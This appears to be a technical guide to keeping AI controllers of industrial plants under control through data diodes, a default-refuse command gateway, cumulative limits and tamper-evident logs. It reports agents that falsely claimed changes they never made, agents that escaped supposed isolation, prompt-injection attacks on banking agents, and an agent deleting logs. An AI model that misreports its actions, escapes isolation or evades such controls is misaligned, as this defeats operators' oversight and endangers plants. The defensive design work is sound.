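An owner can ask the provider for advance notice in the contract, but the provider may be unable to give it during an emergency. The plant should therefore treat the sudden loss of the model as an ordinary fault and practise for it. In at least some drills, staff should block the connection to the provider without warning the control room. The watchdog timer should detect the lost connection, and the fallback controller should take over before anyone finds out why the AI stopped.

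## Physical isolation

Operators can disconnect an AI controller more easily if it has few connections. Physical isolation uses hardware to limit those connections, so that a wrong setting or a stolen password cannot restore them. The table lists forms of physical isolation from least to most restrictive.

| Form | What the hardware rules out | What can still cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software firewall | Nothing, because a program decides what to let through | Anything, if somebody changes the rules or finds a flaw |
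| Separate network | Traffic from devices outside that network | Anything, through a device that sits on both networks |
| One-way link (data diode) | All data in one direction | Any data in the other direction |
| Hard-wired signal | Everything except one value, such as on or off | A false value |
| No connection | All electronic signals | Whatever people carry in or type in |

A physically separate network has its own cables and switches. Many plants instead run virtual networks, which share cables and switches and rely on settings to keep the traffic apart. Those settings can be wrong, as CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) points out, so the protection is closer to a firewall's than to that of a physically separate network.

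A firewall that allows only outgoing connections can also let in instructions from outside. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which agencies from six other countries helped to produce in January 2026, recommends that computers inside the OT network open every connection, so that outsiders find no open port. But replies can travel back along those connections. A PLC could request instructions from an AI system in the cloud every minute and carry out whatever came back, and the firewall would record only outgoing connections.

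### How a data diode works

A data diode is a one-way data link. In a typical design, a fibre-optic cable has only a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, so no data can travel backwards, whatever the software does. The NCSC values diodes because a configuration mistake cannot make the link two-way.

The drawback is that most software needs replies to communicate. When two computers open an ordinary connection, each confirms that it can receive data from the other. The receiver then acknowledges the data it gets so that the sender can resend anything that went missing. Across a diode, the sender's first request would go unanswered and the connection would fail.

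Vendors solve this with a proxy, a program that stands in for the missing partner, on each side of the diode. Allied Solutions' *What is a Data Diode and How Does It Work?* explains that one proxy ends the original connection and the other recreates an equivalent flow of data. The plant's computer connects to the first proxy as if it were the real recipient and receives acknowledgements from it. According to *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, by the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, only the content of each message crosses the diode, and the receiving side starts a new session to deliver it.

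The proxies cannot restore the lost acknowledgements, so the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. If a plant sends 100 readings a second and the link loses one in 10,000, it loses 864 readings a day. Sending every reading twice would cut this to about one every 12 days if the losses were independent. But a half-second interruption would destroy both copies if they were sent close together, so the second copy should be delayed.

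If the receiving computer crashes, the plant's side carries on as normal, and the AI controller may keep working from old data. Every message therefore needs a sequence number and a timestamp, and the AI controller should treat a late reading as a missing one. The government security manual from New Zealand's intelligence agency GCSB recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change in volume can be a sign of malicious activity. This should work well for a waterworks, whose sensors send almost the same amount of data every hour.

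A data diode that only lets data out of the plant stops the AI from changing anything inside. It does not correct the data, so a wrong reading from a stuck sensor still passes through.

### A layout for an AI controller

An outward diode is enough for an AI system that only gives advice, but an AI controller also has to send commands inwards.

A second diode pointing the other way allows traffic in both directions, and Owl Cyber Defense offers separate one-way paths for customers who need this. NCSC calls a pair of diodes an "anti-pattern" if software on the trusted side has to process whatever arrives. The inward diode lets through malicious messages as well as genuine ones, and a flaw in the receiving software could let a malicious message take over the computer. To reduce this risk, NCSC wants hardware to check the structure of incoming data before any software reads it. NCSC's *Cross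 domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns more generally against expecting a single appliance between two networks to eliminate the risk.

A plant could combine these ideas as follows:

1. The plant's data archive sends a copy of its readings through a diode to a second archive in a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ). The AI controller reads only the copy.
2. Commands return on a separate link that accepts one short, fixed message format. Hardware rejects anything else, and a command gateway decides whether each command may go on to the PLC.
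3. The trip has its own sensors, power supply and shut-off valve. Engineers can change its program only from a dedicated workstation that connects to no other network.
4. Another diode sends the trip's readings to the operators' screens. Nothing travels back to the trip.

For the water tank, the inward message might contain only "pump on" or "pump off" and a whole-number target level from 60% to 80%. That allows 2 × 21 = 42 different messages, and engineers can test every one. The message is too short to hold a hidden program. It also cannot express "open every inlet", the worst command that the trip and the monitor previously had to allow for.

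A hard-wired signal could be even narrower. The AI controller could set the target level through an electric current, with the weakest current meaning 60% and the strongest 80%. It could then never set the target to 95%, provided it cannot change how the PLC reads the current. Even a narrow path can carry a harmful sequence of commands, such as switching the pump on and off every few seconds until the motor burns out, so the layout still needs the gateway.

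The separate workstation follows advice that the industry adopted after the Triton attack. *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, by Jamal and Daniels, specialists at Saudi petrochemical and oil companies, lists guidelines under which engineering workstations never connect to any network except the safety network. It also describes a common design in which the control system can send the safety system requests to reset or bypass a trip. An AI controller inside that control system could send the same requests, so the trip's link to the screens should carry data only outwards.

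CISA's December 2025 guidance supports the outward half of this layout. It favors pushing data out of OT over giving the AI standing access, and for data going to business networks it recommends one-way transfers and a staging area with an audit trail. It does not require hardware to enforce the one-way flow, so an owner could follow it with firewall rules alone. Its worked example is a maintenance system that can only read OT data and needs no return path. An owner who wants AI control has to design that path, which is more dangerous than the outward one.

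### What still crosses the gap

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control equipment had no internet connection. The operators' screens showed normal readings while this happened because they depended on equipment that Stuxnet had altered, so the operators could not tell that the plant had lost its isolation. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The same checks would help staff detect a loss of isolation.

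An isolated plant still needs new software, which somebody has to bring in. Jamal and Daniels note that complete isolation makes staff depend on USB drives, which are hard to protect. NCSC gives the example of an infected laptop that spreads malware when someone connects it to a production network. CISA's zero-trust guidance recommends checking the digital signature on removable media before allowing access and, where possible, opening files in a closed test environment first. A signature shows that an update came from the vendor, but it doesn't protect the plant if an attacker has already compromised the vendor, as has happened.

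An AI system with no connection to a plant can still affect it through people. Suppose the system recommends raising the tank's trip limit from 95% to 97%, and a technician types in the new value. The technician has become the return path, and the hardware cannot filter out bad advice. Isolation still slows this route to human speed, which gives a second person time to check the change against the trip's design.

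Isolation can also fail unnoticed. In several tests in 2026, AI agents that their developers believed to be isolated reached outside systems. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC warns of agents finding and exploiting weak settings, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks. For especially risky work, it prefers a disconnected environment that already contains the tools and information. The strictest of its four levels of network restriction allows no external network and requires a model that runs locally, so an AI controller that depends on a cloud model cannot meet it.

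### Objections to isolation

Physical isolation is compatible with zero trust, an approach that assumes an attacker is already inside the network and checks every request for access. Many security specialists prefer zero trust and distrust isolation because it can make owners complacent. CISA calls segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, one of the most effective controls in operational technology (OT), but warns owners not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap alone for security.

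Isolation slows patching because somebody has to carry each update to the equipment. But OT updates usually have to wait for planned downtime anyway, and CISA discourages patching at other times unless the risk of an attack is unusually high. It wants faster patching for devices at the edge of the network, such as remote-access computers. NCSC says staff can maintain modern boundary devices without disrupting the process behind them. Neglect may be the greater danger, since Jamal and Daniels warn that people tend to relax security on systems they think of as isolated.

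Vendors often need remote access to fix faults. NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the vendor logs in to an intermediate computer in the DMZ that relays the session to the equipment. The plant opens the connection only when it is needed, so if a vendor needs two hours a month, the route is open for 24 hours a year instead of 8,760. This helps less against an AI controller that can wait for the session, so the plant should switch to its fallback controller before it lets the vendor in. For work on the trip system, it is safer to require the vendor to come to the site.

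Operators can keep monitoring an isolated system through outward diodes. NCSC's plan for isolating a site during an attack allows staff to keep the diode links up while they cut everything else. Completely isolating the trip would be worse for operators because they would need a second set of screens. Jamal and Daniels point out that this divides operators' attention when alarms sound. Sending the trip's readings to the main screens avoids the problem, although the control network could then alter what those screens show. A small separate display for the most important readings would be a reasonable compromise.

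Cost and expertise are more serious problems for small utilities. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* argues that the smallest industrial sites generally lack the knowledge to interpret NCSC's principles. Waterfall has an interest in simple hardware answers because it sells one-way gateways, but the point is plausible. NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, and accepts that organisations with few resources will have to set priorities. It also allows software to enforce one-way traffic, and reserves hardware for higher risks.

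A small water company could start by wiring a float switch directly to the pump and unplugging the vendor's modem between visits. If it cannot afford a safe return path for commands, it can have the AI recommend settings and an operator enter them. Manual entry would lose some efficiency, but the delay hardly matters for a tank that takes hours to fill.

### Testing the isolation

An assessor should start at the trip and at each PLC and follow every cable to its other end, rather than rely on network drawings. NCSC notes that these drawings may omit an unsecured radio link, and that purchased equipment can contain undocumented devices. The assessor should therefore also look for antennas, modems and unused ports, and ask how the last ten software updates entered the plant.

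Accounts need the same treatment, because a shared login can connect two networks that have separate cables. For each account, the assessor lists every system it can open and who can reset its password. CISA advises against any direct trust between the office and plant login systems. The isolation has failed if the AI controller's account, or an administrator who can change that account, can also log in to the trip's workstation.

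In the last step, the assessor tries to send a packet, a small unit of network data, the wrong way through the diode. The assessor connects a listening device on the plant's side and first sends it a packet from within the plant to confirm that it works, since a broken device would also receive nothing. The assessor then sends packets from the AI's side, and none should arrive. On a link that relies on a firewall, the assessor should also try to send data back inside a reply to an outgoing connection. If the data gets through, the link is not one-way.

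The inward command link needs a different test, because some messages should pass. The assessor sends messages that are too long, have the wrong format or ask for a level of 95%, and checks that none reaches the PLC. These tests should be run on a test rig or during a planned shutdown, because CISA warns that even ordinary network scanning can take old equipment offline.

A passed test remains valid longer for a diode than for a firewall. A diode keeps blocking traffic in the wrong direction unless somebody replaces it or adds another cable, so the assessor mainly has to repeat the inspection. A firewall's result applies only to the rules in force on the day of the test, so the assessor has to repeat the packet test after every change.

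## Permissions that refuse by default

A narrow command link limits what an AI controller can send, but somebody still has to decide which of those commands it may send, and when. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight of the main principles for making these decisions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), for computers that many people share.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to permit a command that the AI controller needs, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains. If the system instead allows everything except a list of banned commands, a command that should have been on the list gets through, and nobody may notice until it does harm.

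Another principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. An AI controller that fills a tank needs to set the speed of one pump, but not to change alarm limits or create user accounts.

These principles need one adjustment for a physical plant because a process, unlike a file, can keep changing after the system refuses a request. If a pump is filling a tank too fast and the system refuses a command to slow it, the water keeps rising. Engineers therefore have to decide what the equipment should do after each kind of refusal.

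### One command through the gateway

The command gateway is the component outside the AI controller that every command must pass through. Suppose the tank's pump is running at 50% of full speed and the AI controller asks for 52%. The gateway makes these checks:

1. **Identity.** The command carries a digital signature from a sender on the gateway's list.
2. **Permitted action.** "Set pump speed" is on the AI controller's list. "Change the trip limit" is not, so the gateway would refuse it without needing a rule against it.
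3. **Permitted range.** The speed must stay between 40% and 60%.
4. **Rate of change.** The speed may change by at most 2 percentage points a minute, and it has not changed in the last five minutes.
5. **Present plant state.** A sensor that the AI controller cannot alter shows the tank 71% full, and nobody is working on the pump.
6. **Expiry.** The command is valid for 30 seconds. Without a time limit, a command delayed for an hour could speed up the pump when the tank is nearly full.

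If the command passes every check, the gateway sends it to the PLC and reads the setting back. Otherwise, the gateway refuses the command. Engineers can also mark some commands for referral to a person, and the gateway refuses those if nobody approves them before they expire.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested a similar gateway on a real air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language-model agents could change one setting per run, and the gateway checked the range, the step size, the hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time between changes. It also checked whether a person had recently changed a setting, which helps keep an agent from overriding an operator.

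In 14 live runs, the gateway received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setting the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target range in 12 runs. No setting changed except through the gateway, but no run included a deliberate attempt to bypass it.

The plant-state check matters because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built 15 pairs of cases in which the same command should be allowed in one plant state and refused in another. In one pair, the command was to open a tank's inlet valve, with the tank 50% full in one case and 96% full in the other. Given only the command and the rules, none of four small language models could reliably tell the cases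 apart. No model could, however capable, because the two cases in each pair look identical without the plant state.

When Taukoor and colleagues also supplied the state, the models got between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, but this was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. A gateway with explicit rules and trustworthy readings therefore has little need for a language model's verdict.

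### Legal steps that add up

Even a gateway that enforces every limit on individual commands can let through a harmful sequence. With the limits above, the AI controller can raise the pump from 40% to 60% in ten steps of 2 points, one a minute. Each step is within the limits, but the pump crosses its whole allowed range in 10 minutes.

A cumulative limit slows this down. Suppose the pump's speed may not differ by more than 6 points from any speed it had in the past hour. The AI controller can raise the speed 6 points in three minutes but must wait for the rest of the hour before continuing, so crossing the range takes about three hours. An operator who looks once an hour will always find the pump within 6 points of its speed at the last check.

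The AI controller could still raise the pump's speed by 2 points one minute and lower it again the next, which would wear out the pump without breaking the cumulative limit. A maximum of four reversals an hour prevents this.

Combinations of commands need their own limit. Suppose the pump adds 0.6% of the tank's capacity a minute at 60% speed, the fastest allowed, and the AI controller can also set the outlet valve to release between 0.2% and 0.6% a minute. Running the pump at 60% with the outlet at its narrowest setting keeps both within range but raises the level by 0.4% a minute. The tank would go from 80% full to its 95% trip limit in under 40 minutes. If inflow could exceed outflow by only 0.2% a minute, the same rise would take at least 75 minutes.

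| Limit | What it catches | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range: 40% to 60% | A command for 90% | A jump from 40% to 60% |
| Rate: 2 points a minute | The jump | Ten small steps in 10 minutes |
| Cumulative: 6 points an hour | The ten-minute climb | A reversal every minute |
| Reversals: four an hour | Rapid cycling | A fast pump with a narrow outlet |
| Combination: net inflow of 0.2% a minute | The fast pump with the narrow outlet | A slow, steady fill, which the level check or the trip has to stop |

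The gateway also has to account for changes that it has allowed but the equipment has not yet completed. Otherwise the AI controller could command a faster pump and a narrower outlet in the same second, and the gateway would allow both because it checked each against the old readings. If two AI controllers share the tank, the limits must apply to their combined commands.

Cumulative limits can also block a necessary correction. If the pump is at 60% and the tank is filling too quickly, the hourly limit would prevent the AI controller from slowing the pump below 54%. The gateway could exempt reductions in pump speed when its own sensor shows that the tank level is high. Engineers have to choose exemptions separately for each process, because a slower pump would be wrong if the tank were nearly empty.

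All these limits require the gateway to remember earlier commands. *Sapien* (2026), a design for office agents, argues for the same kind of memory, using the example of a request to refund whoever sent money last week. Permission to make any payment would be too broad, so its rules allow a refund only if the agent has found the sender and the amount in the past week's transactions. A plant could similarly allow the pump to start only after a separate sensor confirms that the outlet is open.

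Operators of plants with hundreds of commands cannot write a rule for every combination. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a running budget, from which the estimated harm of each command run without review is subtracted. When the budget runs out, further commands need another route. This works only if the estimates are high enough. For example, a budget of 1 allows 20 commands with an estimated harm of 0.05 each, but if the true expected harm is 0.1 each, the total is 2, twice the intended limit.

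### Why the AI must not hold the rules

An AI controller may not follow rules that are only written in its instructions, although putting them there would be simpler. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an AI agent on simulated airline customer service. The agent had the airline's written policy in its instructions, yet 66.3% of the changes it tried to make broke that policy.

A check inside the AI's own software is only slightly better. An agent that can edit files or run code there may be able to edit the check, and a fault that crashes the software could disable both. The gateway should therefore run on separate hardware, hold the only credentials that the PLC accepts, and be the only route to it. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every request, including those made during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

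The gateway also should not rely on the AI controller's account of what it has done. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed them. A gateway that calculated the hourly change from these reports would have counted changes that never happened.

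Joo and Kim's agents were not told their limits and learned them from refusals. A disobedient AI controller could learn its limits the same way, so the limits have to work even if the controller knows exactly what they are. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise argue that protection should not depend on keeping the design secret.

An assessor must ask not only whether the AI controller can edit the rules, but also who else can edit them, who can give someone that right, and so on up the chain. If the AI controller can reset an engineer's password, it can in effect edit any rule that the engineer can. A safer arrangement requires two people to approve each change at a workstation that the AI controller cannot reach.

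### Permissions that go stale, grow or get borrowed

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers language-model agents in office IT and refers readers to CISA's separate principles for operational technology. The agencies say organisations should use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting one run a pump already goes beyond that advice, so the guidance is best read as a minimum.

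The agencies warn against checking permissions only once, when the agent starts. In one scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker has taken over its scheduling tool, and the attacker uses those approvals to reach account functions. For the tank, an approval from 8 a.m. may be wrong by noon if a technician has started work on the pump. The agencies want a central system to verify identity and permission for every request.

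Fixing permissions at the start can also make an agent less useful. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested office agents on two tasks in a row. Agents finished the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when their permissions were fixed at the first request, and in 41 of 60 when the system set new permissions for each request. A language model wrote those permissions, but in a plant, the gateway should check each request separately against rules that people have approved.

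Privileges also tend to grow. Suppose an engineer gives the AI controller access to a second pump during a repair and forgets to remove it. Nothing goes wrong, so the access remains, and after several such repairs the AI controller can operate half the plant. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued only when needed. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief can do little with it the next day. However, it doesn't protect against a disobedient AI controller during that hour, and automatic renewal would make it effectively permanent.

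A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody uses to do what they could not do themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write to the billing file. Users did not, but they could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that a user could name the billing file, and the compiler would overwrite it. The computer allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to the file, not the user's.

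The agencies give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The example shows how an outdated permission check, excessive privileges and a confused deputy can combine.

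The same thing could happen at the tank. Suppose a maintenance agent can read the tank's data but cannot set the pump, so it asks the AI controller to run the pump at 60% for a test. The command would have a valid signature and be within range. To block it, the gateway needs a record of who made the original request, and should allow only what both the requester and the AI controller have permission to do. The requester has to sign the request, because otherwise the AI controller could name somebody else.

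The agencies also suggest dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". At the tank, a Reader could study maintenance notes, which might contain planted instructions, but could not send commands. An Orchestrator would plan, and an Actuator would send only the short messages that the gateway accepts. This division limits what an attacker gains from taking over one agent. It does little against ordinary mistakes if all three agents use the same model, and a harmful plan could still pass from one agent to the next.

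Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges. They should be able to pass privileges on only with approval, or if the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave it. The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This proposal is more doubtful because AI models often make the same mistakes, so such a vote should not replace the gateway's fixed rules.

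### How well outside rules work

Most measurements come from simulated office work. Yu and colleagues built a gateway that turns a written policy into fixed rules. It cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in an airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail test. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gateway in place, but its success at the tasks did not fall. The researchers were testing their own company's system.

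They also tested it on simulated banking tasks with planted instructions to send money to an attacker. These attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent, a system that writes new rules for each request, and never with the fixed rules. Progent often failed when a request did not name an account, such as paying a bill "like last month", because its rules could not restrict the payment to the right one.

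The fixed rules also reduced the share of banking tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 79.2% to 70.8%. The effect was more extreme in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), where full outside enforcement cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero but also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or tool. A gateway's success rate at stopping attacks is therefore of little use without its rate of wrong refusals.

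*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a real machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. An agent wrote the machine's instructions, and control software outside the agent enforced limits on the machine. The researchers had not tested those limits against deliberate attempts to break them. The software also had no model of the coating process, so the researchers had to judge the finished coatings separately.

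The closest comparison to an industrial emergency is a simulation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) put language-model agents in charge of responding to 20 fault scenarios in a chemical plant, with separate safety functions that the agents could not bypass. With the smallest of four models, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when the only check was whether it could carry out the agent's actions. It stopped in 7 with fixed checks and in 15 with a language model acting as judge. The other three models did better, with 5 to 8 stops with added checks. The numbers are small, but they favour fixed checks for a weak model.

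### Where rules fall short

A gateway can enforce only the rules someone thought to write. In 8 of Yu and colleagues' 288 banking attacks, the policy let the agent send the planted payment because the customer had paid the recipient before. In a plant, a command can be within every limit and still make a fault worse. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) stresses that instrument safety requires hardware interlocks and human approval for risky operations as well as range checks. The gateway should therefore never replace the trip.

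The rules can be wrong, especially if an AI writes them. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn policies into rules, and one rule required users to log in before any action. It also blocked the two tools needed for logging in, so nobody could have done anything. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. A similar rule in a plant might require a confirmed water level before anyone could restart the sensor that measures it.

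Overly strict rules can block recovery from a fault, as Vyas and Mercangöz point out, and they give staff a reason to widen the limits. An operator whose AI controller keeps hitting the hourly limit during a morning peak may raise the limit from 6 points to 20 and leave it there. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend making protection easy to use so that people apply it routinely. A temporary exception that takes two minutes to request and ends automatically is safer than a permanent change. Referring every doubtful command to a person instead would soon overload the reviewers.

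To watch for these problems, operators should count refused commands by reason and by sender. In Joo and Kim's runs, 11 of the 25 refusals were for the same chilled-water setting, which the agents' background information recommended adjusting. The cause was a conflict between that information and the permissions, which the total alone would not have revealed.

A low number of refusals may mean that the gateway has stopped checking commands. Staff can test this every day by sending a command slightly outside the limits, such as a pump speed of 61% when the limit is 60%. The gateway should refuse it, and if it doesn't, the extra percentage point will do no harm.

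Tracking the number of open exceptions shows whether the limits are gradually loosening. A plant that opens three a month and closes two will have 12 more after a year. Each exception needs an owner and an expiry date, and a manager should see how long the oldest has been open. If staff keep renewing the same exception, engineers should review the underlying rule.

Unused permissions are the easiest to remove. If an AI controller may send 40 kinds of command but has used only 12 in the past year, engineers should ask why it needs the other 28. Some may be needed only in winter or in rare emergencies. The gateway could allow those with a person's approval and refuse the other unused commands.

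## Action logs that can be checked

The action log records which commands the AI controller requested, which ones the gateway allowed or refused, and which ones the equipment carried out. Operators need an accurate log to count refused commands, notice a slow loss of safety margin, or investigate an accident.

### Who writes the log

The command gateway should record each request and decision, and the equipment should record what it received and did. Neither should copy the AI controller's own account of its actions, since the agents in Joo and Kim's paper sometimes reported changes they had never made.

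ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software patches can write to every file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

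An entry for one command at the water tank could look like this, if the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres:

| Field | Example | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | No. 4118: AI controller asks for 52% pump speed | Gateway |
| Inputs seen | AI controller read 70% full, gateway's own sensor read 71% | Gateway |
| Rule applied | Pump limits, version 12: allowed | Gateway |
| Approver | None required | Gateway |
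| Command sent | Set pump speed to 52% | Gateway, confirmed by PLC |
| Measured effect | Flow rose from 5.0 to 5.2 cubic metres a minute | Separate flow meter |
| Time | Request 14:03:07, command 14:03:08, effect 14:03:40 | Each device |

The log also needs to record refused commands. CISA adds that the AI's identity in the log should be distinct from any ordinary user's or machine's, so investigators can tell its actions from a technician's. The request number matters most when several agents share a job. ASD's ACSC warns that fragmented logs make it hard to find which agent caused an error. A number that follows the request through every device lets investigators connect the entries.

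### From a hash to a signed checkpoint

Even if the AI controller cannot write to the log, an administrator or an attacker with the administrator's password could alter an entry after an accident. Cryptography can make the change visible to anyone who checks, but it cannot prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

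In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody changes entry 2 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, every hash from that entry onwards changes. But they can recalculate all 999 hashes in a fraction of a second, so a hash chain alone gives little protection.

The log machine therefore issues signed checkpoints. Every minute, for example, it uses a secret key to sign the latest hash, the number of entries and the time, and somebody else keeps a copy of the checkpoint. If staff later recalculate the chain up to that entry and get a different hash, they know that the log has changed.

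Checking a long hash chain is slow because proving that an old entry is still in place requires working through all the later ones. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that such a proof could need 800 MB for a log of 80 million events. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

### A tree with four entries

In a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until it has a single hash, called the root, that depends on every entry.

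Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so suppose that each hash has only two digits. To combine a pair, multiply the left hash by 3 and the right hash by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. (Anyone could forge such a simple hash, so it serves only as an illustration.)

| Hash | Calculated from | Original | After a change to entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash 1 | Entry 1 | 12 | 12 |
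| Hash 2 | Entry 2 | 47 | 71 |
| Hash 3 | Entry 3 | 29 | 29 |
| Hash 4 | Entry 4 | 05 | 05 |
| Left branch | Hashes 1 and 2 | 65 | 33 |
| Right branch | Hashes 3 and 4 | 22 | 22 |
| Root | Both branches | 49 | 53 |

Changing entry 2 changes its hash, the left branch's hash and the root. An inspector who kept the original root, 49, would see that the new root doesn't match it.

The inspector can also check entry 2 without seeing the other entries. The log machine supplies entry 2, hash 1 (12) and the right branch (22). The inspector hashes the entry to get 47, combines 47 with 12 to get 65, and combines 65 with 22 to get 49. The two supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof.

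Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 2²⁰ entries (about a million), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A second kind of proof shows that nobody changed the old entries as the log grew. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The log machine supplies one hash that covers entries 5 to 7, and the inspector combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes can need more hashes, but a proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

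### Outside witnesses

Checkpoints are of little use if the only copies are on the plant's own computers. Anyone with the secret key could rewrite the log, sign new checkpoints and delete the old ones. The log machine could also show operators one history and a regulator another, each with a valid signature.

The plant should therefore send every checkpoint to an outside witness, such as a regulator or a neighbouring water company, through an outward data diode if necessary. The witness keeps the last checkpoint and asks for proof that each new one extends it. The AI controller and the plant's administrators must have no access to the witness's computers. Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that at least one auditor is honest, and requires auditors to compare the checkpoints they receive to detect conflicting histories.

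An attacker who takes over the log machine can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every minute and 120 commands an hour, those entries cover about two commands.

The working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate authority could mistakenly issue a thief a certificate for a bank's website. Public logs do not prevent this, but they make it hard to keep the certificate secret. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how they work. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and web browsers can refuse certificates without one. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

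Laurie and colleagues' specification, RFC 9162, is experimental, although it draws on experience with the first version. They acknowledge that it does not prevent a dishonest log from showing different histories to different users, so users have to trust each log to some extent.

Users could compare what they have seen, which researchers call gossip. But Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, found that the few existing ways of doing this were not ready for near-term use. A newer proposal, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), has other parties check the log and add their own signatures to the authority's. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.)

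A plant has an easier problem than the web, because it can choose two or three witnesses in advance and give their contact details to the regulator. Water companies could also witness each other's logs. Maniatis and Baker (2002) proposed a similar scheme in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, in which computer services that do not trust each other link their histories together.

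Plants could also adopt the signed timestamp. If the PLC refused any AI command that arrived without a receipt from the log, no AI command could reach the pump until the log machine had accepted an entry for it. But a failed log machine would then stop the AI controller, so the watchdog timer should switch to the fallback controller when receipts are missing. The trip and the fallback controller must work without receipts.

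### Drafts for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 adapt these methods to AI agents. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless renewed.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common data format for recording an agent's sessions and messages. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes an append-only log for agents, modelled on RFC 9162.

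In the draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) has an independent "Evidence Custodian" hold the records, while the company that runs the agent signs them. SCITT is a framework for publishing signed statements about products and software. Emirdag points out that a company can alter logs it controls, and wants records that outsiders can verify without the company's cooperation. In a power or water plant, the gateway should produce the signed records, because the AI controller could otherwise choose what to submit.

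*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses more on authority. Existing audit records often capture separate events without showing who delegated the task or how the agent's permissions changed. In the confused-deputy example at the tank, a log with only the AI controller's signature would not identify the maintenance agent that made the original request. The paper's design also uses remote attestation, in which a device provides evidence of the environment that produced a record. A gateway could use this to show that it was running the approved version of its rules.

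These drafts are worth watching, but an owner should not wait for them, because hashes, signatures and Merkle trees are mature and a plant can adopt a standard record format later.

### What the log cannot prove

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still be incomplete. If a command reaches the pump through a forgotten modem, it bypasses the gateway and is never logged, so there is no tampering to detect. Crosby and Wallach's guarantees likewise apply only once a device has correctly inserted an event, and the two note that a malicious device could insert garbage.

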